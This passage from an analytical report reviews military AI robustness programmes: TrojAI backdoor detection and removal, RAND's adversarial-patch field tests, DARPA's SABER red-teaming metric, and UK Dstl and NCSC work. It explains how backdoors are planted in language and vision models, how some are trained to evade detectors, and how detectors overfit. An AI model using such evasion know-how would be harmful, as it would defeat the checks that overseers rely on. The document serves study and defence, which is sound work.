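Trigger inversion runs the model to try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. The detector takes clean photographs of, say, stop signs and uses the model's gradients, as a white-box attacker would, to search for a small patch that makes the model give them all a particular wrong label. A big enough patch will fool almost any model, but an unusually small one should fool a backdoored model. The detector repeats the search for other labels and raises an alarm if a suspiciously small patch works for any of them. It can then show the buyer the patch.

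The search for a trigger can be very slow. In a 2022 round on object detectors, the time limit was ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most promising objects and labels. Text poses a different problem, because words cannot change gradually as pixels can. Purdue's PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The probabilities can change smoothly, so the detector can follow the gradient towards the most likely words.

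Purdue's detectors had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92 in the first four rounds on traffic signs, and between 0.92 and 0.94 in five rounds on text. The next table compares the best AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in later rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
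| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Maze-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The report calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", but the table only partly supports this, since weight analysis did as well or better in five of the seven rounds. The test team's choices affected the outcome. Weight analysis benefits when all the models are derived from the same original model, which became more common in later rounds, while trigger inversion does better on models trained from scratch.

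The maze results are also only loosely an example of trigger inversion, because SRI's detector did not reconstruct triggers. The agents had to cross a grid without stepping in lava, and the backdoored ones walked into it when they saw the trigger. The detector measured how each part of an agent's view affected its choice of move, which showed that the backdoored agents lacked the normal aversion to lava.

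### Backdoors built to escape detection

Most TrojAI rounds used fairly simple backdoors, so high scores are weak evidence that a detector would catch a backdoor made by an attacker who knows how detectors work. One performer team developed GRASP, a way of training backdoors so that gradient-based searches miss them.

Mazeika and colleagues ran a public competition on evading backdoor detection in 2022. Entrants first built backdoored digit classifiers that known detectors were meant to miss. Against the best entries, those detectors did no better than guessing, with AUCs of about 0.5. The organisers then used one of the winning methods to make 1,000 test models, half of them backdoored, and asked entrants to identify which ones were backdoored. The established detectors reached AUCs of at most 0.60, but the two best new ones scored a perfect 1.00. One came from Di Tang, a TrojAI performer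 at Indiana University, and the other from an Indiana team.

Future detectors may therefore find backdoors that current ones miss, at least in small networks. But cryptographers showed in 2022 that an attacker can in principle plant backdoors that no practical test will find. Partly because of that result, TrojAI shifted towards removing backdoors, which might work even when detection fails.

### Perfect scores on language models

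Large language models entered the programme in 2024. A trigger could be almost any phrase, so Purdue's BAIT searched for the planted response rather than the trigger. The backdoored models had been trained to answer the trigger with a fixed sentence. Once such a model has produced the first word of that sentence, the rest tends to follow, regardless of the prompt. BAIT therefore tries every item in the vocabulary as the first word of the response to a set of harmless prompts, and reports a backdoor if the model gives one continuation unusually high probability. BAIT and an SRI method that looks for memorised text both had an AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round.

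The test was small and rather easy. It had only 12 withheld models, and their makers had trained them to memorise their trigger phrases word for word. One model, given the word "mercury", always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

Researchers at the SEI then tried the four top detectors, all of which had perfect scores, on 12 leftover models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. An attacker might well accept a less reliable trigger if it is harder to find, particularly in a chatbot, where they can try it many times. Yet when the SEI repeated the experiment with detectors for question-answering models, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. The weakness may therefore be specific to the language-model detectors, though it is hard to be sure with so few models.

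For a later round, the test team removed the fixed response. A triggered model answered the user's question properly and then drifted into an advertisement for a made-up product, writing a new one each time. This should be much harder for BAIT, which depends on a fixed sentence, but the report's table of trigger-inversion results has no score for that round. The report's executive summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete. That is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores unless one considers that those models were built to give a fixed response.

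### Detectors that learned the test

Overfitting was a problem throughout, with many detectors learning the peculiarities of a round instead of the general signs of a backdoor. To measure this, the test team ran detectors from three traffic-sign rounds on models from one another's rounds, which were held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021.

Most detectors did badly on models from rounds other than the one they were built for. Arm's December detector, developed with the San Diego team, was good on the December models but poor on the August and February ones. A team that included Purdue and Rutgers made the most progress. None of its December detectors worked well on the February models, but some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. These rounds all involved the same task. Running the detectors on text models required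 rebuilding them, and the report concludes that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another.

Some detectors, however, did well on new tests within the same domain. SRI's maze detector had an AUC of 0.98 on a new set of mazes without adjustment, and BAIT got a perfect score on its first attempt at a revised version of its round.

In February 2021, three early submissions from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the published models and poorly on the withheld ones, which suggests that they had memorised the published set. Without the withheld models, the submissions would have looked successful. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams don't seem to have tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

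A later analysis found that many detectors were robust to changes in a model's architecture but very sensitive to how long and how fast it had been trained, which an attacker could easily vary. On *Results*, the page that explains the leaderboard, NIST warns that the scores apply only to the data set used and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". A detector's top score in a round is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on other models.

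### Natural trojans

Clean models sometimes behave as though they had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this a "natural trojan" and give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. An enemy could build a soccer field on a military base to make the classifier label the base a school, without tampering with the model. Under TrojAI's rules, a detector that flagged this classifier would lose marks, even though the warning might be useful to the classifier's owner.

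If such weaknesses were common, they could have made the answers NIST used to score the detectors unreliable. The test teams checked this on the traffic-sign models of September 2022 by searching both clean and backdoored models for patches that would fool them, including small ones that resembled the planted polygons. In backdoored models, some of these patches worked more than 80% of the time. When the attacked sign had a planted trigger, 73% of these highly effective patches produced the same wrong label as the trigger, so the search had probably rediscovered the backdoor.

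Once the researchers set aside the rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. The teams concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the scores. The results are reasonable evidence of that for one round and one type of trigger.

False alarms remained a problem. In several rounds, the clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged as backdoored had received more training against adversarial examples than other clean models. The test team had added that training to make planted triggers easier to tell from natural weaknesses, so it may have partly defeated its purpose. The pattern didn't appear in every round, and nobody has established the cause.

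### Taking the backdoor out

Removing a backdoor is a compromise, since any treatment strong enough to disable the trigger may damage the rest of the model. TrojAI scored removal with a measure called fidelity. Let $S$ be the share of attempts in which the trigger works before treatment and $A$ the model's accuracy on clean inputs, with $S'$ and $A'$ the same figures afterwards. Then

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{S-S'}{S}\times\frac{A'}{A}.$$

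If a treatment cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. For clean models the first factor is set to 1, so only a loss of accuracy lowers the score.

Removing backdoors worked well on traffic signs. SRI reports a fidelity of at least 0.94 for its best method, which corrects the signals inside the network while it runs, and 0.52 for pruning weights. But SRI had used material that few buyers would have: it trained its method on 288 models from an earlier round, half of them with known backdoors, and used pictures containing the triggers.

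Backdoors were much harder to remove from language models. On the leaderboard in late December 2024, the best of seven entries had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time in the models it treated. Another entry cut the triggers' success rate to 41%, the lowest of the seven, but the models' average score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam used to measure accuracy, fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. An entry named after NIST's own sample code came third.

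No method in the programme could guarantee that a backdoor was gone. The measurements cover only the triggers the test team planted, and a buyer doesn't know which trigger to test. Applying a removal method to every model as a precaution also makes clean models slightly worse for no benefit.

### Lessons, and the outsiders who stayed away

The final report recommends that organisations keep a dedicated AI red team, or use a certification body, and combine several safeguards instead of relying on one detector. The programme's data support combining methods. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, although the gains did not always carry over to the holdout models.

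Reese and colleagues also note that TrojAI did not cover speech models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, and that it only began to deal with attacks on the later stages of training a language model. Making enough good test models became harder as models grew. The June 2020 round had 1,200 models, and the first language-model round had 24.

IARPA published the data and opened the leaderboard to anyone partly because it wanted the wider research community to take part. According to the report, outside participation was lower than the organisers had hoped, but it gives no reason. The entry requirements may have put people off. Outsiders had to name a contact at an institution and package their software to NIST's specification. If the software failed to start, they had to upload a new version and wait for the server's next ten-minute check. The published models were easier to use, and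 researchers around the world have developed new methods on them without appearing on the leaderboard.

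## How did the Pentagon move from benchmarks to red-teaming military systems?

GARD and TrojAI tested models mostly on computers and with civilian data, so neither programme could show whether an enemy could fool a working drone or truck. An attack on a benchmark usually assumes that the attacker can give the model any image, but an enemy hiding from a surveillance drone cannot choose the camera angle, the distance or the weather. Much of the danger found in laboratories might therefore disappear outdoors.

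### RAND's Jeep in the desert

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, looked for attacks that an enemy could really carry out. Its scenario is a near-future conflict in which the United States is searching for a valuable enemy object. The United States has more data than people can examine, so AI systems screen the output of cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications, and people review only what the systems flag. The enemy wins if the systems miss the object.

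The study assumed that the enemy had to change something in the physical world. Altering the data directly would mean breaking into an American network, and an enemy who had managed that could do more damage than by changing pixels. The study also left out decoys, which work by causing false alarms, partly for lack of time and money and partly because the sponsor preferred to exclude them.

The first experiment measured how much keeping a model secret protects it. The team trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of subjects such as cars and dogs, and it labelled 73% of new images correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had to guess the design and collect other training images still cut it to 18%. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, too little to make the classifier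 useful. It might help more in practice, because the images in CIFAR-10 are so alike that an attacker can easily train a close copy of the model.

One defence against model theft left the models less accurate under attack. An army could split its training data three ways, train a model on each part and keep two in reserve in case an enemy stole the first. But each model then learns from less data. Under the same blind attack, these three models were only 10% to 12% accurate, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data.

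For the second experiment, the researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They put printed adversarial patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. They had designed the patches with complete knowledge of the three object detectors they were targeting, which is the best case for an attacker. When they added patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches worked only at low altitude, because above about 100 feet the camera could no longer make out the pattern.

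Real surveillance takes place from much further away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to have any effect, so it could not hide a moving vehicle. They added that even if a patch worked on 99% of video frames, the detector would still spot the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, since video runs at about 30 frames a second. That calculation assumes errors on different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a patch that fools a detector on one frame will probably fool it on the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer.

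The detectors were also rather poorly suited to the test. None had a category for Jeeps, two had been trained on satellite images of towns, and one often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The finding about altitude is still convincing because it depends on what the camera can resolve.

The radar tests were simulations. The researchers scored a detector from 0 to 100 on how well it located and identified military vehicles. Adding simulated reflectors to the vehicles cut its score from 57 to 32, but retraining it on similar images raised the score to 56. An army can only retrain its detector like this if it notices the attack, and the researchers acknowledge that attacks meant to hide things are hard to notice.

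The audio tests compared a computed attack with crude distortion. A speaker-identification program was right 82% of the time on Mandarin recordings. The computed attack reduced this to 70%, while two simple distortions reduced it to 56% and 32%. The comparison is unfair to the computed attack, which its inventors had designed to fool transcription software. Against transcription software, it could succeed every time, but only when the attacker fed the altered file straight into the program. It failed when the researchers sent the file by radio.

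The study was least reassuring about audio. A newer attack by other researchers had worked over the air in 70% to 100% of tests without inside knowledge of the model, although such tests usually took place in quiet rooms with the microphone next to the speaker.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects "pose less risk" to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective options. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other researchers had picked their best examples.

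They recommended combining different sensors, since a patch that fools a camera will not fool a radar. But they warned against relying on a simple vote among the sensors. In 2018 an experimental Uber car with three types of sensor killed a pedestrian in Arizona, although nobody was attacking the car. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movements.

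The study provides good evidence that printed patches will not hide a truck from a distant aircraft. It provides much less evidence about a ground robot that passes within a few metres of an object the enemy has placed, and none about an enemy who gets into the network.

### The case for testing the whole system

A group of defence and intelligence researchers had already argued that break-ins should be considered. The Adversarial AI Working Group (A2IWG) brought together people from across the Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies to share work and avoid duplicating it. Shipp, Clouse and five colleagues set out the group's plans in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Capabilities* (2020). They worked for Army research centres, a National Security Agency laboratory, West Point and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence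 Center.

The group chose three topics: how robustness to attack relates to the broader idea of trustworthy AI, how to secure a complete AI system, and which weaknesses each kind of learning has. Securing the complete system matters most here. Most research defended only the trained model, but an attacker can also interfere during data collection, training or installation, and damage at an early stage carries through to the later ones.

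Shipp and colleagues noted that cybersecurity already had red teams, penetration tests and audits for whole systems. AI needed equivalents, but there was too little research on how to carry them out. They also doubted that results would transfer between fields, because defences that performed well on images and spam had shown limited success in detecting intruders on computer networks.

Their advice on measurement was sensible, and much of it also applies to GARD and TrojAI. They wanted researchers to give every attack the same budget, test random samples instead of picking examples, and check that differences were statistically significant. They also asked when a percentage is the right measure of risk. An average over many trials may hide a rare failure that could be catastrophic even if it happened only once.

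The working group and RAND disagree less than it first appears. RAND argues for ignoring break-ins because an intruder has better things to do than mislead a model. That is often true, but destroying a system alerts its owner, while an intruder who quietly misleads it may be able to continue for months. Neither study tested which tactic an enemy would prefer. The working group's paper shows that whole systems have more places to attack, but it contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how much harm an enemy could do there.

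By 2025, Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer who co-wrote the paper, was managing SABER, DARPA's programme for red-teaming AI on the battlefield. The role gave him a chance to investigate the question the paper had left open.

### SABER's premise

DARPA had accepted much of RAND's criticism. Its programme web page, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA complained that researchers usually assume full access to a model and perfect control over its inputs. It regarded laboratory results as an upper bound on what an attack could achieve, and wanted to know how close an attacker could get in practice.

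The bound applies only to attacks that laboratories have tried. Bastian's main concern was that an enemy might combine several kinds of attack, which could do more damage than any one alone. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to prospective bidders, Bastian (2025) listed four things the Pentagon lacked: tools for red-teaming AI in the field, tested procedures for using them, a place to do the red-teaming, and rules for certifying the people who do it. The Pentagon had established test procedures for ordinary cybersecurity but few equivalents for AI.

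SABER covers ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. It includes AI that recognises or classifies things, but not language models or other generative systems. Bastian said industry was already red-teaming generative systems but paying little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems.

### Who attacks, who supplies and who judges

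DARPA divided the work among three teams.

- The research team consists of outside contractors. Several of them develop attack techniques and tools, and one combines these into a single toolkit. The first group can draw on physical objects, cyber operations, electronic warfare and attacks on the model itself.
- The blue team supplies the vehicles and drones, which already exist, and helps to run the experiments. Its members are developers that DARPA or other parts of the government were already funding.
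- The government team plans the exercises, uses the contractors' tools against the vehicles and measures the results. It may include national laboratories, university research centres and government specialists.

One weakness of SABER is that the same government team carries out the attacks and judges how well they worked. In GARD, the evaluator was separate from the teams it scored. DARPA acknowledged that its main score for SABER measures the government team most directly. That team has no product to sell, but it has an interest in showing that its tools improved, and DARPA did not mention an independent check.

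Contractors are not responsible for defending the vehicles. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would pass findings to the blue team, but that making the vehicles more robust was outside the programme. Anyone attending the exercises needs a security clearance.

DARPA also ruled out conventional attacks. A team may break into a vehicle's computer to interfere with its AI, but may not bypass the AI and take over the steering. This rule keeps the programme focused on what is new, but it also means that SABER cannot test RAND's claim that an enemy would often do better with conventional methods. Testing that claim would require running both kinds of attack on the same vehicle and comparing the damage and the cost.

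### Two exercises, eight experiments

DARPA planned a 24-month programme. It would start with four months of preparation, followed by two nine-month exercises and two months for writing up. Each exercise would have four experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months, each lasting at least a week. Bidders had to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point.

In the first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle drives cross-country to a destination, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, the red team tries to make rotary-wing drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance. Both exercises measure whether a machine does its job, which is much closer to what a commander cares about than the share of images a classifier gets wrong.

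The first experiment in each exercise provides a baseline, with the government team using only existing tools and procedures. The contractors' work is introduced from the second experiment onwards, and comparing the results with the baseline should show whether the new tools make much difference.

DARPA said that the red team would start without passwords, planted backdoors or copies of the model's weights. It later told bidders that it would vary the level of access, from white-box to none. These plans are compatible if the white-box trials are for comparison. Running the same attack with different levels of access would show how much an enemy gains from stealing the model. RAND had measured that gain only on tiny photographs.

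Bastian argued that the two types of machine differ enough for the lessons to apply to other systems. The trucks follow fairly predictable paths and have many kinds of sensor, possibly including radar and laser ranging, while the drones fly freely and rely mainly on cameras. The choice is reasonable, but it covers only two types of machine, and TrojAI's detectors often failed on models that differed much less than trucks and drones do.

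### How SABER scores a red team

DARPA's measure is called AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE). It depends on three quantities, each between 0 and 1. $P$ is the share of its normal performance that the machine keeps under attack. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 16 km/h under attack, $P$ is 0.8. $T$ is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and $C$ is its cost, both scaled so that 1 is the maximum. The weights $w_P$, $w_T$ and $w_C$ express how much each quantity matters, and they add up to 1. Then

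$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{w_P P+w_T T+w_C C}.$$

Lower values of $P$, $T$ and $C$ are better for the attacker, so a higher ARTE means a more effective red team. The lowest possible score is 1, and there is no upper limit.

Including time and cost improves on GARD's scores, which did not distinguish an attack that took a month from one that took a minute. Dividing by normal performance is also sensible, because the terrain gets harder from one experiment to the next, and the red team should not get credit when a vehicle slows down for rocks.

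A weakness of ARTE is that savings in time and cost can make up for a lack of damage. DARPA has not published the weights, so the five possible results in the table use assumed weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost.

| Result | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline attack | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| More damage, somewhat faster and cheaper | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.54 |
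| Same damage, twice as fast at half the cost | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.54 |
| Vehicle stopped completely, no savings | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| No attack at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The second and third results get the same score, but the vehicle loses half its speed in one and a fifth in the other, the same as in the baseline. An army deciding whether to send the vehicle into battle would want to know which had happened.

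The last row is an extreme case, but it shows what is wrong with the formula. A red team that makes no attack spends no time or money and leaves performance at 100%, yet it scores as well as one that stops the vehicle. The formula also favours attacks that take very little time and money and do almost nothing. With this baseline, making no attack beats the real attack unless performance has a weight of more than about 0.83.

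DARPA set targets for the increase in ARTE over the baseline: 10% by the third month of each exercise, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth. Bastian's presentation lists the 20% figure as a "metric" and the other two as "goals", which suggests that the 20% target is the firmest. The next table shows how to reach each target from the baseline above through damage alone or savings alone.

| Target | ARTE needed | $P$ needed if time and cost stay at 1 | $T$ and $C$ needed if $P$ stays at 0.8 |
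|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The two improved attacks that score 1.54 are about 38% better than the baseline, so they would pass the first two targets and just miss the third. A red team that relied on damage would have to slow the vehicle to 29% of its normal speed to reach the final target. One that relied on savings would only have to halve its time and cost, with the vehicle no slower than in the first month.

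Halving the cost of an attack matters because an enemy can repeat a low-cost attack. DARPA said ARTE was meant to show a range of trade-offs instead of a single best attack, and it may work well for that purpose inside the programme. A headline ARTE figure would be nearly useless to outsiders unless DARPA also published $P$, $T$ and $C$.

Three other choices affect the scores. DARPA has already fixed the targets but will decide how to scale time and cost only after the baseline experiment. It may also change the weights between the exercises, and scores for vehicles and drones would then not be comparable. As with GARD, a poor baseline makes progress look easy, because a government team that was clumsy in the first month could improve by 10% through practice rather than the new tools.

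Bastian also proposed using the inverse of ARTE as a stand-in for operational security risk. The inverse falls as attacks improve, from 0.90 to 0.65 in the example, so a low figure means high risk, the opposite of what readers would expect. His definition of $P$ for the drones contains a similar slip. It divides the mission failure rate by the success rate, which, taken literally, would make $P$ rise when an attack works. The definition in the call for proposals avoids this problem.

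### Contracts, but no results so far

DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 and awarded the first contracts in February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), an entry in a database of government contracts, records 51 bids and an award of up to $3.9 million to BAE Systems. Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million on the same day, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner.

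These three contracts come to about $12.6 million. Kitware is working on attacks in the physical world. It is unclear which contractor is responsible for the shared toolkit that the government team's work depends on.

The BAE contract runs from February 2026 to January 2028. If DARPA is keeping to its original schedule, counted from the start of the contract, the ground exercise began in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will run from March to November 2027. Three of the four ground experiments should therefore have taken place by now, including the one that tests the 20% target.

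DARPA has published no results from any of them. As of early December 2026, SABER has produced a plan, a scoring method and a set of contracts, but not yet any public evidence on whether RAND was right.

### Tools that outlast a programme

DARPA's programmes end after a few years, so much of the routine testing falls to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon body that received some of GARD's tools. Its main contribution is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of testing software. The office issued a software challenge for JATIC in November 2022, as Intelligence Community News reported, and has since paid companies to develop the parts.

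CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of official slides, describes several tools. One divides data into training and test sets without favouring any group, another checks the labels for mistakes, and a third turns test results into standard presentations. The office also offers a ready-made computing platform called RAVEN, which runs in the cloud or on local machines, for teams without a suitable one.

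Kitware, the SABER contractor, supplies two more tools. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes one that shows which parts of an image influenced a model's answer and another that tests "natural robustness", meaning how well a model performs under disturbances nobody caused on purpose. Both are free to use and modify. The company finished the first phase of its work and then received $2.2 million for another year.

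The tools described here are useful, but they test for ordinary faults. A model can perform well despite fog and camera shake and still fail against an attacker. JATIC makes it easier to run good tests, but leaves each model's project team to decide whether to test it against an attacker.

In July 2026 CDAO still listed JATIC as a programme on its website. How many weapons projects use it is unclear.

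The office's written guidance is similarly mild. The testing section of CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* lists six questions for organisations. They cover whether the measures suit the mission, whether testers examine the whole system as well as its parts, how the organisation will monitor the system in use, and when to retire it. The questions are good, but none mentions an attacker. Organisations answer them for themselves, and there is no pass mark. The office's website carried the same six questions in July 2026.

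A Federation of American Scientists policy memo, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking in Testing and Evaluation*, urged the office to go further. It called for safety thresholds during procurement, a shared store of benchmarks, red teaming before deployment, and an end to the office's reliance on vendor-led pilot projects.

### Two hundred people and three chatbots

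The office ran its own red-teaming exercises, but on language models, which SABER leaves out. Its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme (CAIRT) invites large numbers of people to look for faults. An exercise in spring 2024 offered a financial bounty. An outside organisation, Humane Intelligence, ran the next one, which dealt with military medicine.

According to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, more than 200 people took part in the pilot, including clinicians and health analysts from the armed forces. They tested three popular language models in two roles, summarising doctors' notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

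The 800 findings were potential vulnerabilities and biases, though the headline of CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) calls them all vulnerabilities. The total is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because 800 faults would be alarming in a thousand conversations but might not be in a hundred thousand. It also doesn't show which of the three models was safest or how many of the findings could have harmed a patient.

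The choice of participants was a strength because a clinician can spot a dangerous omission in a summary that a security specialist would miss. But most participants were probably looking for mistakes an honest user would run into, rather than attacking the models as a hostile intelligence service would. The exercise tested the models' fitness for hospital use more than their resistance to enemy attack.

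The Pentagon expected the exercise to yield benchmark data for judging future vendors and tools. The data would be more valuable than the count, because testers could run the same checks on every new model. It is unclear whether anyone has since used the data to accept or reject a product. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the pilot complemented the office's efforts to speed up adoption of generative AI, so the office looking for faults was also promoting the technology.

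### The operational test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, is in a stronger position to make red teaming routine because the Pentagon's operational test procedures already call for it in cybersecurity. It is uncertain whether DOT&E's AI guidance calls for anything comparable. In March 2025 Bastian told bidders that no equivalent existed for AI security and that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

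SABER may supply what is missing. Its partners include DOT&E, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, according to SIGNAL Media. The government team must document its procedures for others to use, and a test office could adopt them even if the ARTE scores turned out to be uninformative.

In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, warned that the capabilities of both American and enemy systems "far exceed" the airspace available for testing, and asked for money to enlarge test ranges and connect them.

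## How did the United Kingdom organise the work around Dstl?

Britain's publicly documented work consists of small contracts, exercises and rules rather than one large programme like GARD or TrojAI. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, is central to it, but other organisations ran some of the most informative tests.

### A laboratory that buys in research

Dstl's scientists advise the ministry, set research tasks and take part in trials with the armed forces. Much of the research is done outside Dstl, which works with companies and universities "whenever possible", according to its *AI and data science*. Suppliers can register on R-Cloud, a system that matches them to Dstl's requirements, or join one of two standing contracts for AI work, Serapis and Astrid. The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) funds ideas from newcomers. Dstl is also a partner in the defence programme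 of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, and its staff led a NATO paper in the field.

The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of June 2022 assigned this work to a new body. The Ministry of Defence (2022) warned that enemies might poison its data or corrupt hardware in its supply chain, and promised "a centre to assess and mitigate AI system vulnerabilities and threats". It made the Defence AI Centre the focal point for AI research and technical questions, and left policy to a separate unit. The ministry also acknowledged that AI in defence had "no single overall owner".

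The Defence AI Centre is a joint venture whose core team comes from Dstl, which provides the science, and the ministry's digital and equipment-buying organisations. Dstl also led the centre's experimentation hub, DAIC-X, whose tasks included working out good practice on AI testing and vulnerabilities.

### What Dstl asked for in 2022

Dstl's *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI systems* (2022) is a statement of requirement for one of the hub's research contracts. Dstl uses this kind of document to tell bidders what research it wants to buy. This one is dated two weeks before the ministry published its strategy.

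Explainability methods are meant to show why a model gave an answer, for example by highlighting the parts of a photograph that influenced it. Dstl wanted to know whether they could also reveal where a model is easy to fool. If a vehicle detector relies heavily on windscreen shape, for instance, an enemy could hide a truck by covering its windscreen. The supplier would look for such weak spots and then for rules that could protect the system from bad inputs, whether malicious or accidental.

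Dstl required the supplier to use real cameras, to study at least one object detector and one segmentation model (which divides an image into labelled regions), and to do part of the work on a commercially available robot. The supplier could use open-source models, and the ministry provided no data or equipment. At most 15% of the effort could go on surveying existing research. Dstl also asked for controls and null hypotheses, which here would mean checking whether the spots a method flags are easier to attack than spots chosen at random.

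The supplier had to report progress every two months and deliver a final report and working code by the end of March 2023. The report had to cover approaches that failed as well as those that worked, and the supplier had to publish all the research in open-access, peer-reviewed journals and conferences. These are good terms, partly because failures are the results a contractor is least likely to volunteer. GARD has no public tally of which approaches failed and which worked.

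Dstl's test of success was much looser than DARPA's. Dstl would accept the report if it met the requirement, let a member of the hub's technical team understand the progress made, and was written in plain British English, on time and within budget. There was no numerical target, and no separate team to check whether the weak spots were real. This is defensible for research at this early stage, since a badly chosen target can mislead, as GARD's comparison with weak baselines did. But a supplier could satisfy the contract with a method that didn't work, provided the supplier explained the failure clearly.

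Dstl was more exact about choosing the supplier. It gave each bid a score $s_i$ of 0, 3, 7 or 10 on six criteria with weights $w_i$ adding up to 1, and ranked the bids by

$$\frac{10\sum_i w_i s_i}{\text{price}}.$$

A bid rated "good" on every criterion gets 7 each time and a technical score of 70, while one rated "excellent" throughout scores 100. An excellent bid at £100,000 would therefore lose to a good one at £69,000. The thresholds are slightly inconsistent, because Dstl would stop considering bids that scored below 65, but a bid needed 70 to win.

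### Patterns that hide a van

Dstl has also paid for work on attacks against AI systems. DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, published in April 2025, describes its support since 2020 for Advai, a small British company that looks for ways to make AI fail. Advai began with attacks on image and language models, then worked with Dstl on printed patches that disrupt computer vision. By April 2025 it was finishing a second phase of work directly with Dstl.

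Advai's chief executive, David Sully, said a drone might mistake a van for a tree or miss it. He also said the company could design its patterns with or without inside knowledge of the model, and make them look like existing patterns so they didn't stand out. Such a pattern could be used to test British systems, but an army could also paint it on its own vans to hide them from enemy drones.

DASA was describing its own investment and gave no success rates or distances. The missing distances matter most because RAND's printed patches worked only at low altitude.

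### The cyber centre's map of attacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approached the problem from the attacker's perspective. In August 2022, it published simple principles to help developers build secure machine learning systems. Roke, a technology contractor, lent the NCSC a specialist to work with the centre's team.

They first listed the known attacks and worked out what access each one needs, from data collection to the finished model. A red team then attacked a generic machine learning workflow to find its weakest points. Many attacks that looked different needed the same access. Someone who can write to the training data, for example, can lower a model's accuracy, make it fail on one class of object or plant a backdoor. Protecting the data store makes all of these attacks harder, including variants not yet invented. Each of the resulting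 principles describes how to reduce a weakness and lists the attacks that exploit it.

This is an efficient way to set priorities because a developer can act on it without predicting the next attack. But it does not cover printed patches, which an attacker can place in front of the camera without any access to the workflow.

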